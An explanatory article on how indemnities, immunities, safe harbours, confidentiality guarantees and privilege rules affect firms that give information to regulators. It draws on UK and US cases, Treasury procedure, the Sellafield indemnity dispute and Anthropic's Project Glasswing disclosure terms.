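# Government indemnities and legal protection for firms that give information to regulators

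## What an indemnity is and how it differs from other legal protection

An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay another party's losses or legal costs if a specified event happens. The legal claim against the protected party still stands, but the other party pays it. Companies exchange such promises in ordinary contracts. For example, Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) that the share prospectus of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, discloses "uncapped indemnities", which have no limit on the amount owed. Governments also give indemnities, usually to firms whose work is risky but useful to the public.

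Some firms want similar cover before they give information to a regulator, because the information could get them sued, fined or blamed. Governments have mostly responded in other ways, by barring the lawsuit, keeping the information secret or reducing the penalty. People often call all of these "protection", although each leaves the loss with a different person.

### A supplier, a bank and a regulator

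Suppose a software company built and maintains a British bank's payments system. Its engineers discover a flaw that would let an intruder move customers' money. The company's contract with the bank requires it to keep everything it learns about the bank's systems confidential. An official at the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, then phones to ask what the company knows.

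The supplier answers. As a result, word of the flaw gets out, corporate clients leave, and the bank puts its loss at £5 million (the sums here are invented). The inquiry also reveals that thieves had already used the flaw to take £20 million from customers. The bank refunds the customers and wants the money back from the company that wrote the faulty code.

The £5 million claim is disclosure liability, which the supplier faces only because it handed over the information. The £20 million claim is underlying liability, which comes from the flaw itself and would exist no matter who revealed it. Disclosure does not create the second claim, but it may be the reason someone brings it. A firm deciding whether to disclose will consider both liabilities, and a law that removes one may not affect the other.

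American banks faced a version of this problem in July 2026, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, which *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes as an AI-powered clearinghouse for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that shared its vulnerabilities with the hub could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A bank that reports a weakness in its own systems may not break any promise of secrecy. It would then mostly face underlying liability, and a rule that excused only breaches of confidence would help it little.

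### Asked or ordered

It matters a good deal whether the PRA official was asking or ordering. Disclosure is voluntary when a firm gives information to an authority without a legal duty to do so, and compelled when a law or binding order requires it. A request from a powerful regulator can feel like an order, but an English court will not necessarily treat it as one.

The High Court dealt with a case similar to the supplier's in 2019. The owners of FBME, a Tanzanian bank with a branch in Cyprus, had hired two private investigators to look into money-laundering allegations by FinCEN, the financial crimes unit of the US Treasury. The retainer contained strict confidentiality terms, but the investigators later gave material to FinCEN and to the Central Bank of Cyprus. Former shareholders of the bank sued them, according to 7KBW's *Saab v Dangate Consulting Ltd & Ors* (2019). One defence was that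 the Cypriot central bank had compelled the investigators to hand the material over. The documents referred to "requests" and the consequences of failing to meet them, and Mrs Justice Cockerill held that this was not "the language of compulsion", according to Pinsent Masons' *PIs breached confidentiality by disclosing bank investigations*.

The investigators also argued that the public interest justified what they had done, but that defence is narrow. The judge found most of their assertions "premature and speculative", and thought they had added little to what the regulators already knew. The High Court's own summary of the case, *Saab v Dangate and others* (2019), adds that a contractual promise of confidentiality carries more weight than the general duty of confidence alone.

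The software supplier would have a better argument than the investigators had. Its information is specific, it concerns a present danger, and the regulator does not yet have it. But the supplier made its promise in a contract, and it would not learn whether the argument worked until after the bank had sued. Even a supplier that wins may not recover all its legal costs.

A cautious supplier would therefore ask the official for a formal order. *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the PRA require information, by written notice, from a company that provides a service to a bank. The PRA's *FINMAR Financial Stability and Market Confidence Sourcebook*, an older text, gives "a software supplier" as an example. But the PRA can serve the notice only if it believes that the service, how the company provides it, or an interruption to it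 seriously threatens the stability of the country's financial system, or probably would. A flaw in the payments system of one of the largest banks might meet this test, but the same flaw at a small lender could fall short even if it ruined the lender's customers.

Procedure can also delay the order. The PRA's *The financial stability information power* (2014) commits the regulator to giving notice of a proposed demand, with reasons and time to respond, unless it needs the information without delay. The PRA also considers whether it could get the information more readily elsewhere. Here the obvious alternative is the bank, which the PRA can order to supply information under a separate power. The supplier would then be spared the order, provided that the bank knows about the flaw and how serious it is.

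Since 13 July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the PRA and the Bank of England have directly overseen four very large suppliers as "critical third parties": Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must maintain open and timely communication with the regulators, particularly during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The FCA's handbook (2025) also allows it to demand a report on such a supplier by an outside expert. An ordinary software house has no such standing duty to communicate, so it cannot use one as an excuse for giving information to regulators.

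Regulators still receive plenty of important information without ordering anyone to provide it. In May 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, requested a meeting between Anthropic and members of the Financial Stability Board, a group of finance officials, central bankers and securities regulators from the G20 countries, to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find security flaws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Will Update Regulators on Mythos’ Cyber Vulnerability Findings* reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic agreed to attend. This is voluntary disclosure, even though a central bank governor requested it.

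### Who bears the loss

If the state had given the supplier an indemnity against disclosure liability, the bank could still sue for its £5 million and a court could still find a breach of contract. The state would then use taxpayers' money to reimburse the supplier for the damages, and for its legal costs if the indemnity covered them. Such an indemnity would not normally cover fines, because a government that refunded its own regulator's penalties would in effect be cancelling them.

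An immunity, by contrast, bars a claim or penalty altogether, so the bank could not recover the £5 million and would bear the loss itself. British law already provides an immunity for disclosure in section 342 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, but it covers auditors and actuaries of financial firms, not software suppliers. An auditor or actuary breaches no duty "merely because" he or she gives a regulator information in good faith, reasonably believing it relevant to the regulator's functions, whether or not the regulator asked for it. The word "merely" limits the immunity to the act of disclosure, so an auditor who reports a problem after years of careless audits can still be liable for the audits.

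A safe harbour is immunity, or a lighter penalty, for those who meet stated conditions. For example, Parliament might provide that a supplier is not liable to its client for reporting a dangerous flaw if it reports within 72 hours and sends only the technical details the regulator needs. A supplier that reported on the fifth day would not have this protection. Safe harbours appeal to governments because they can choose which behaviour to reward, but firms have to worry about whether they have met every condition.

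A confidentiality guarantee covers what the regulator does with the information after receiving it. According to the *Explanatory Note* carried by Better Regulation, section 348 of the same Act prevents the regulator, and anyone who obtains the information through it, from passing on confidential information without consent, subject to exceptions in regulations. Consent must come from the person who supplied the information and, if different, from the person it concerns, so here both the supplier and the bank must consent. This makes a leak less likely, and so reduces the risk of much of the £5 million loss, but it does not stop the bank from suing. It can also do little to hide the source if the regulator asks the bank about a flaw that only one outside company knew of.

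Regulatory leniency means that an authority reduces or waives its own penalty for a firm that comes forward. In the best-known programmes, run by competition authorities, the first cartel member to confess commonly escapes the fine, but the customers it overcharged can still sue. Leniency usually binds only the authority that grants it. If the flaw had also exposed personal data, a promise from the PRA would not bind the data protection regulator.

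The table shows how each arrangement affects the supplier's liability for disclosure, assuming the bank would win in court if the law let it sue.

| Arrangement | Who bears the bank's £5 million loss | Can the bank still sue the supplier? | Can a regulator still punish the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | The supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Indemnity | The state, up to any cap | Yes | Yes |
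| Immunity | The bank | No | Only if the immunity stops at private claims |
| Safe harbour | The bank if the supplier met the conditions, otherwise the supplier | Not if the safe harbour covers private claims and the supplier met its conditions | Less severely or not at all, if it covers penalties and the supplier met its conditions |
| Confidentiality guarantee | The supplier, though a loss is less likely | Yes | Yes |
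| Regulatory leniency | The supplier | Yes | Less severely or not at all |

Another remedy, which needs no statute or public money, is for the party that benefits from the secrecy to give it up. Anthropic did something close to this in May 2026. It had given selected companies access to Mythos to look for security flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing, with confidentiality terms in the agreements. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, objected that a non-disclosure agreement was preventing participants from warning others, in a letter included in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific agreement of that kind and that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, but it loosened the terms so that they could share findings with regulators, among others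 (Babu, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could then formally warn smaller banks about flaws for the first time, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

A waiver releases a firm only from its duty to whoever grants the waiver. A Glasswing partner may still have promised its own clients secrecy, and it remains liable for any harm a flaw has caused. In the supplier's case, the waiver would have to come from the bank, which has the most to lose from the regulator's attention.

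### Why indemnities for harm belong in the comparison

Pure indemnities for disclosure, in which a state promises to pay whatever a firm loses by handing over information, are rare. The well-known state indemnities mostly cover harm caused by an activity, such as a nuclear accident or losses on a rescued bank's loans. Cost is probably part of the reason. An immunity needs no budget and a formal order costs little, but an indemnity leaves the government with a contingent liability, a sum that it will owe only if a specified event happens and whose size it may not be able to predict. Indemnities also weaken the incentive to disclose carefully. Alan Sheeley, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, concluded from the FBME case that a "document dump" on a third party is dangerous for the person who makes it. An indemnified firm would have less reason to be selective. Economists call this moral hazard, the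 tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

Indemnities for harm are still relevant to disclosure because, in several of these arrangements, the government agrees to carry part of the firm's liability on the condition that the firm tells the state what it knows. A firm that lies or withholds information loses its cover under what lawyers call a forfeiture condition. Protection from liability for harm may be worth far more to the firm than protection for the act of speaking.

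Suppose the supplier thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will trace the £20 million theft to its code if it stays silent. Silence then has an expected cost of £2 million. Reporting without protection would cost £25 million if both claims succeeded. An immunity for the disclosure alone would reduce that to £20 million, and an indemnity for the harm alone, conditional on reporting, would reduce it to £5 million. Either way, reporting would still cost more than silence. Leaving aside penalties, reputation and conscience, the supplier would report only if the state dealt with both liabilities, or if the chance of being traced were much higher than one in ten.

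## How giving information to a regulator can create liability

The bank's £5 million claim against the software supplier was for breaking a promise of secrecy, the most familiar way for a disclosure to cause a lawsuit. The supplier would also face other risks, because its files may contain customers' details, accusations against other people and its own lawyers' advice, and it cannot be sure where the regulator will send them. Disclosing such material can create a new claim against the firm, or it can just give evidence to someone who already has a claim, which makes the underlying liability more expensive.

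### Promises of secrecy

A firm can have a duty to keep information secret under a contract or under the general duty of confidence, which English courts impose on anyone who receives private information in circumstances that plainly call for discretion. A firm that breaks either duty may have to pay damages, and a court can forbid the disclosure if it learns of the plan in time. Neither duty has a general exception for disclosures to regulators, as the private investigators in the FBME case found.

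There are often good reasons for such promises. A company that joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing and let the Mythos model search its software would have a list of ways to break into its systems. Babu reported that the partners who asked for confidentiality were worried that attackers would target them. Secrecy for a limited time is also normal in the software industry. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a repair is ready before then, about 45 days after the repair is ready. Repairs can be slow, and by 22 May 2026 the maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

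Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected to Glasswing's terms in a letter that his office published. He argued that a large hospital or utility, for example, should be able to warn smaller ones running similar software, and that no AI company should use contracts to impede disclosure to the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies. He also asked OpenAI to free participants in its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, from any such restrictions. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that lawmakers were concerned such restrictions could hinder defence, although Gottheimer is the only one it names.

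Anthropic loosened the terms to let partners share tools and code as well as findings, at their own discretion but subject to the norms of responsible disclosure. Gottheimer's office presents the change as a response to his letter, but American Banker reports that Anthropic had told partners about it in the days before he released the letter. Anthropic had little to lose by loosening the terms, so partners didn't need state protection before they could speak to regulators. A partner could still keep quiet about a flaw, and one that published the details before a fix existed might still be in breach.

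Anthropic has since merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers of access, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### Personal data

Information about a fault often includes information about people. The supplier's records might show which customers lost money and which of the bank's engineers approved the faulty code. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's version of it require a firm to have a lawful basis for passing on such data, even to an authority. A legal obligation is one such basis, but a firm without an obligation usually relies on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. If it gets this wrong, those people can claim compensation and the data protection regulator can fine it. In the most serious cases,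 the fine can be up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or a fixed maximum, whichever is higher.

The obligation also has to come from the right country's law. To trace terrorist finance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed payment records from the American office of SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT complied after negotiating limits on how the Treasury could use the data. When newspapers revealed the arrangement in 2006, the Belgian privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, and the EU's data protection authorities jointly agreed. An American subpoena did not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR's predecessor. The Belgian commission closed the case two years later without a penalty, so SWIFT's losses were mostly damage to its reputation, legal costs and the cost of changing its systems.

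The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for firms to disclose data voluntarily to British authorities. A firm does not have to weigh its interests against those of the people the data describes if it is answering a request from a body that states it needs the data for a public-interest task that has a basis in law. The supplier should therefore ask the PRA official to put the request in writing and say what the data is for. It must still send only the data needed to answer the request, and it could often remove the customers' names.

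### Defamation

Suppose the supplier tells the PRA that a rival contractor introduced the flaw, and this turns out to be false. A statement to a single official is enough for a libel or slander claim. English law protects many such statements through "qualified privilege", a defence for people who speak under a legal, social or moral duty to someone with an interest in hearing them. (This is unrelated to legal privilege.) The defence fails if the speaker acted from malice, for example by making an accusation it knew was untrue.

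Statements made during a formal investigation can have stronger protection. In *Mahon v Rahn (No 2)*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2000, two stockbrokers sued the partners of a Swiss bank over letters the bank had written to a securities regulator and the Serious Fraud Office. The stockbrokers had found the letters among papers that prosecutors disclosed in an earlier criminal case against them. The court held that the letters had absolute privilege, which defeats a libel claim even if the writer was malicious. It reasoned that the regulator had been investigating whether the men were fit to carry on investment business, a process that could lead to something much like a trial. A firm that volunteers an accusation before any investigation has begun may have only the qualified defence, and might then have to fight a long and costly case about its motives.

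This is probably the easiest kind of disclosure lawsuit for a careful firm to avoid, because the firm can report what it observed and let the regulator decide who is at fault.

### Loss of legal privilege

When something goes wrong at a company, its lawyers often interview the staff and write a report on what happened. That report may be the most useful document a regulator could obtain, and just as useful to someone suing the company. Legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers out of court proceedings, normally lets the company withhold it from both. American courts also protect "work product", the material lawyers prepare for litigation. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, which a witness may still have to describe.

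A company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider generally loses the privilege. Companies have therefore asked American courts to recognise "selective waiver", under which they could show a document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else.

One federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, agreed in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* in the late 1970s. A company had given its lawyers' report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, in response to a subpoena. The court held that the company could still withhold the report from a civil opponent. It explained in a single paragraph that companies might otherwise be less willing to hire independent lawyers to investigate them.

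Almost every other appeals court to consider the question has disagreed. The fullest survey is in the Tenth Circuit's *In re Qwest Communications International Inc* (2006). The SEC and the Department of Justice were investigating Qwest, a telecommunications company. Qwest gave them more than 220,000 pages of protected documents and withheld another 390,000. Its confidentiality agreements with both agencies stated that it did not intend to give up any privilege. Investors who were suing Qwest over many of the same issues demanded the 220,000 pages. Qwest said that agreements in other lawsuits would also oblige it to give the same documents to plaintiffs across the country. The court refused to protect the documents, noting that the confidentiality agreements did little to restrict the agencies, which could disclose the material whenever this would further their duties. The Supreme Court declined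 to review the decision (McGrath and Cross, 2006, *The Supreme Court Declines to Review Qwest on "Selective Waiver"*).

Courts that reject selective waiver do so mainly because privilege exists to help clients speak frankly to their lawyers, while selective waiver helps them speak to the government. They also think it unfair for a company to use a document to win favour with one opponent and hide it from another. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia wrote in 1981 that a client cannot "pick and choose among his opponents".

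Judge Danny Boggs of the Sixth Circuit made the best case for selective waiver in a 2002 dissent, which the Tenth Circuit quotes. He argued that plaintiffs lose very little from it, because without it the company would usually not show the document to anyone. The majority accepted that selective waiver would help investigators, but it saw no obvious limit to the rule and thought that private lawsuits were also a valuable way of enforcing the law.

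Much depends on whether companies would stop cooperating. The Tenth Circuit was sceptical, because Qwest had handed over its documents while the investors' lawsuit was pending and after nearly every appeals court to consider selective waiver had rejected it. The Department of Justice, which stood to benefit from selective waiver, took no position. This is good evidence about companies that are already under investigation and hope for lenient treatment, but much weaker evidence about firms that nobody suspects, because they can avoid the problem by saying nothing.

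The rule also applies to victims who seek the government's help. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and film producer, was in business with the heirs of Superman's creators when documents were stolen from his office and reached DC Comics, the heirs' opponent in a dispute over royalties. He asked federal prosecutors to investigate. At his request, they subpoenaed the documents and stated in a letter that they would not give them to private parties unless a law or court order required it. Toberoff handed over the documents without removing the privileged passages, and DC Comics demanded copies. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Pacific Pictures Corp* (2012) that he had lost the privilege despite the prosecutors' letter. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that the loss applied to "all third parties".

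The Ninth Circuit thought that Congress should decide whether to create a new privilege, and observed that Congress had mostly declined to do so. Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which Congress enacted in 2008, limits when disclosing one privileged document also waives privilege in related documents that the company kept back. It does not restore privilege in the disclosed document.

For banks, however, Congress has enacted selective waiver. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged information to a banking regulator in the course of its supervision can still assert the privilege against anyone else. This spares banks from having to choose between obeying their supervisors and keeping their privilege, according to Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified*. A related section lets federal agencies share such material with one another without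 destroying the privilege. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do with It* notes that bank regulators can therefore interview a bank's in-house lawyers fully, while privilege usually limits interviews of company lawyers in SEC and Justice Department investigations.

The statute protects "any person", so a bank's supplier could rely on it too, but only when dealing with the regulators it covers. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 but did not add it to section 1828(x) until 2012. Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update* explains that the bureau argued Congress had meant it to have the same powers as the other bank supervisors. A bank that relied on this argument risked losing its privilege if a court disagreed. The SEC and the Department of Justice, the two agencies in the Qwest case, are still not covered.

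English law is more favourable to firms on this point. The Court of Appeal held in *British Coal Corporation v Dennis Rye Ltd (No 2)* (1988) that a company could give privileged documents to the police for a criminal investigation and still withhold them from its opponent in a civil case. The British supplier could therefore probably show its lawyers' report to the PRA on clearly limited terms and still withhold it from opponents in English civil cases. If the supplier were also sued in the United States, the court there might not let it withhold the report.

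### Other agencies and private claimants

Unprivileged documents can also reach agencies that the firm did not expect to see them. In *Permian Corp. v. United States*, a 1981 case from the District of Columbia, a company had given documents to the SEC, and the Department of Energy then asked the SEC for them. Qwest expressly agreed to let the Department of Justice share its material with other federal, state and local agencies, according to the Tenth Circuit. A firm may thus satisfy one regulator while supplying evidence to another that has different powers and no reason to give it credit for cooperating.

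In the 1980s, government inspectors investigating a takeover used their legal powers to make Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, answer questions. Prosecutors obtained the transcripts and read parts of them to the jury at his fraud trial. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1996 that this had made the trial unfair. British law now restricts the use of a person's compelled answers against them in a criminal trial, but the restriction does not generally cover documents that already existed, and the answers can still be used in civil cases.

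Even without a leak, private claimants in American litigation often ask the defendant for copies of everything it gave to the government, which saves them from having to work out what to ask for. Giving information to a regulator may also create new evidence. If the supplier writes the PRA a clear letter explaining how its code let the thieves in, that letter will be very helpful to the bank when it tries to recover the £20 million.

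### Release to the public

Anyone can ask an American federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone else. Courts disagreed for decades about what "confidential" means.

The leading case on voluntary reports is *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. The institute wrote candid reports on mishaps at individual plants and gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC would not release them without the institute's consent. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports.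 The full appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four, holding that information a firm provides voluntarily is confidential if the firm would not customarily release it to the public.

The court kept a stricter test for information that a firm had to provide. An agency could withhold such information only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or cause the firm substantial competitive harm. Critical Mass objected that the distinction invited abuse, because an agency could keep information from the public by accepting voluntary submissions of what it had the power to demand. The majority answered that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public. The objection still has some force, because the NRC did have power over the plants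 and the people living near them had an obvious interest in the reports.

In 2019 the Supreme Court removed much of the difference between the two tests. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received from the federal food stamp programme. A trial court applied the competitive harm test and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association did. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court held that Exemption 4 does not require substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so a prudent firm asks for one in writing.

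*Argus Leader* also shows that a firm cannot count on the agency to defend its secrets. Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to, although other laws often forbid the release of trade secrets. Some newer statutes protect the information from the start. California's AI incident-reporting law, for example, exempts the reports from public-records requests. In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act gives the supplier similar protection, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts anything that another statute forbids an authority to disclose.

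### Conflict with foreign law

One country may require a firm to hand over information that another country forbids it to disclose. In 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks, which had refused to hand over their working papers on Chinese companies that the SEC suspected of fraud. The firms said that Chinese secrecy law prohibited them from sending the papers abroad and that they could face severe punishment at home. An SEC judge found that the firms had built up a large American business while knowing that they might be unable to cooperate with an investigation, and in January 2014 he ordered a six-month ban on the four biggest. They appealed, and a year later each paid $500,000 to settle.

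Some countries have "blocking statutes" that restrict supplying information for use in foreign proceedings. France's, which in its present form dates from 1980, makes it a crime to seek or supply commercial information as evidence for such proceedings, except through official channels. In 2007 France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had approached a director of a French insurer for information to use in an American lawsuit. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that the French statute does not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce evidence. The usual solution is for one government to request the material from the other, which protects the firm but can take years.

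An indemnity or immunity from one state gives limited protection against liability under another state's law. Britain could promise to reimburse a British company for a fine incurred in China, but it could not cancel the fine or an employee's prison sentence.

### How a legal duty to disclose changes the risk

A formal order or a statutory duty largely removes the risk of a claim for breach of contract or confidence, because private parties cannot agree to break the law. In *Parry-Jones v Law Society*, in the late 1960s, a solicitor tried to stop his professional body from inspecting his clients' confidential files. Lord Justice Diplock held that a legal duty to disclose overrides a contractual duty of confidence, and that any express term to the contrary would be void. Many commercial contracts now contain an exception for disclosure that the law requires, often with a duty to warn the other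 party first if the law allows it. The person whose secret was disclosed bears the loss, as they would under an immunity.

The order protects only the information it covers. If the PRA demands the technical details of the flaw and the supplier adds a file about the bank's other weaknesses, the extra file is a voluntary disclosure. Some obligations also do not count as compulsion. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that its work as a defence contractor had obliged it to show privileged papers to a Defense Department audit agency. The First Circuit replied that this was MIT's "own voluntary choice", even if MIT had made the choice when it became a contractor.

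Asking for an order does not preserve privilege in the United States, though it is the sensible course for the supplier worried about its contract. The Ninth Circuit treated Toberoff's disclosure as voluntary because he had solicited the subpoena and then chosen not to assert privilege, even though the subpoena allowed him to withhold privileged passages. The court accepted that an involuntary disclosure does not automatically waive privilege. But a subpoena does not normally require anyone to hand over privileged documents, so a firm that does so without objecting has usually disclosed them voluntarily.

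The table shows how far a legal duty in the firm's own country closes each route to liability.

| Route | Effect of a legal duty to disclose |
|---|---|
| Contract and confidence | Mostly closed, for the material that the duty covers |
| Personal data | Narrower: the duty supplies a lawful basis, but the firm must still send only what is necessary and send it securely |
| Defamation | Narrower: the duty supports at least a qualified defence, which malice can defeat |
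| Legal privilege | Mostly open, because the duty seldom extends to privileged documents |
| Other agencies and private claimants | Open, apart from limits on using compelled answers in criminal trials |
| Public release | Open, unless an exemption applies |
| Foreign law | Open, and harder to avoid, because the firm can no longer stay silent |

Between 1992 and 2019, an American firm could be worse off handing over information under an order than volunteering it, because the *Critical Mass* rule gave volunteered information more protection from public release. A firm that asked for a subpoena to avoid breaching its confidentiality agreement could therefore have made it easier for a newspaper to get the documents.

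A duty to disclose also does not remove liability for the harm that the information reveals. An order from the PRA would probably protect the supplier from the £5 million claim for breaking its promise, but also give the bank better evidence for the £20 million claim over the faulty code.

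## How governments authorise, limit and account for an indemnity

If the software supplier asked the government to cover either of the bank's claims, officials would have to find a legal power to make the promise, agree its terms and decide where the money would come from. A British minister can often give an indemnity without a new Act of Parliament if the Treasury consents and MPs are given notice, but an American official would usually break the law by promising to pay an unlimited sum.

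### The Treasury's consent

The British rules are in *Managing Public Money*, HM Treasury's handbook for government departments. Ministers may take on contingent liabilities without Parliament's explicit authority, but a department needs a statute to run a regular scheme of support. Without one, it can take on an unusual liability only if the need is urgent and unlikely to recur, and meeting it is in the national interest. The government might therefore be able to indemnify one supplier in an emergency, but it would need a statute to make the same offer to every firm that reports a flaw.

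Departments do not need special permission for liabilities that arise in the "normal course of business", such as the standard terms of a purchasing contract. The main test is whether two private companies would use the same terms. A promise to cover a company's losses from talking to its regulator would probably fail that test.

HM Treasury's *Delegated Authority Guidance*, updated in August 2026, lets departments approve indemnities of up to £3 million outside normal business. Departments must refer anything larger to the Treasury, along with any proposal, whatever its size, that is "novel, contentious or repercussive". A repercussive promise could create costs elsewhere, for example by encouraging other firms to ask for the same. The first indemnity for a disclosure would almost certainly be novel. A department could not easily argue otherwise, because HM Treasury's *DAO 02 26 Novel Contentious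 or Repercussive* (2026), a letter to the officials responsible for each department's spending, makes the Treasury's view binding.

The department then fills in a checklist. Under HM Treasury's *Contingent Liability Approval Framework* (2023), a summary checklist is usually enough for an exposure between £3 million and £10 million, while a larger exposure needs the full checklist. The department must explain why private insurers will not provide the cover, what would trigger a payment, how large the loss could plausibly be and how it would fund the payment. The Treasury expects at least five working days to consider the answers, though it can move faster in an emergency.

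### Notice to Parliament

If the indemnity exceeds £300,000, has no specific statutory basis and falls outside normal business, the minister must also notify Parliament. The minister makes a written statement and lays a "departmental minute", which describes the liability's size, duration and beneficiaries. In July 2025, for example, the government gave notice of a liability connected with the private engineering and construction partners for STEP, a prototype fusion power plant, according to Hansard's *STEP Programme Contingent Liability* (2025).

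The department must normally wait 14 sitting days (days on which Parliament meets) before the indemnity takes effect, so a notice given just before the summer recess may not expire until the autumn. An MP can object by letter, by parliamentary question or by an early day motion, which lets MPs put an opinion on record. The department should not normally proceed until it has answered the objection, but MPs do not vote on the indemnity, and a minister who has answered them can go ahead. The Scottish Parliament has more control, because the Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual* requires a parliamentary committee to approve most indemnities of £2.5 million or more in advance.

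A public minute that named the supplier and explained why it needed protection would alert the bank's customers, and possibly more thieves, to the flaw. In such cases the department can write in confidence to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, and the committee that oversees the department. The chairs receive the same details and notice period, and either can object. Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and Nuclear Transport Solutions Project* (2026) records that the energy department used this procedure for an indemnity that allowed two public nuclear bodies to move old nuclear material from Venezuela to the United States. A similar procedure covers indemnities too urgent for normal notice, after which the department must explain to Parliament what it has done.

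Departments sometimes tell Parliament about liabilities too late. In December 2025 NS&I, the state savings bank, apologised for not telling Parliament earlier about liabilities of about £2 million from a change of suppliers (NS&I, 2025). It had classed them as normal business, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Savings & Investments* (2025). BEIS, then the business and energy department, admitted that an indemnity involving the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority had taken effect in January 2022 before Parliament knew of it, because the authority had not told the department that a lease was final. The firm probably keeps its protection even when Parliament is told late, since a minister's promise can be legally enforceable.

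### The Sellafield indemnity of 2008

The best-documented dispute over notice concerns Sellafield, the nuclear site in Cumbria. In 2008 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns Britain's old civil nuclear sites, chose Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium of American, French and British companies, to run the site. The bidders had refused to take part without an indemnity.

The energy minister, Mike O'Brien, explained why in a Commons debate reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Nuclear Industry Finance* (2008). British law made the operator of a nuclear site liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, but capped its liability at £140 million and barred claims against its suppliers. The United States had not joined the treaties behind these rules, so an American court might hold an American parent company liable without limit, a risk no insurer would cover.

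The Independent on Sunday's *IoS Investigation* described a much broader promise to cover the full cost of cleaning up an accident. O'Brien's narrower version is probably correct. When the UK government notified Parliament in 2014 of an indemnity for the new managers of another group of nuclear sites, it described that indemnity and the earlier ones as covering certain claims outside the British nuclear liability law.

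On 14 July 2008 O'Brien's predecessor, Malcolm Wicks, wrote to Edward Leigh, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, and copied the letter to the chair of the business committee. He said he was placing the letter and the minute in the Commons Library. Leigh replied on 22 July that he had no objection. The authority signed an agreement with the consortium on 6 October, the day Parliament returned from its summer recess. The papers reached the Library more than a week later, on 15 October according to the debate, or 14 October according to a motion published by UK Parliament (2008).

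Paul Flynn, a Labour MP who had been asking about the indemnity since July, accused the government of avoiding scrutiny. Flynn (2008) pointed out in *Parliamentary Oversight Of Sellafield Indemnification* that the government had followed the normal procedure in February for a similar indemnity at Drigg, a nearby waste site. O'Brien blamed a junior official for failing to send the papers to the Library.

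Documents the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that this was only part of the explanation. In March an official had discussed cutting the 14 days' notice to five. By early June officials had decided to write to Leigh instead of giving the House even shortened notice, and to lay a minute in the autumn. They wanted to avoid delay because they thought the site's unstable management was a safety risk. The clerical error may well have happened, and would explain why the papers were missing, but MPs had no formal notice because officials had decided not to give it.

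Flynn and the newspaper both said that the papers arrived 75 days after the deadline for objections. This is right only if the period was 14 working days from 14 July, ending around the start of August. The normal procedure counts sitting days, and at most seven of the 14 fell before the recess, so the period would have lasted until mid-October. Even if the minister had given normal notice on 14 July, the authority could not have signed on 6 October without breaking the rule.

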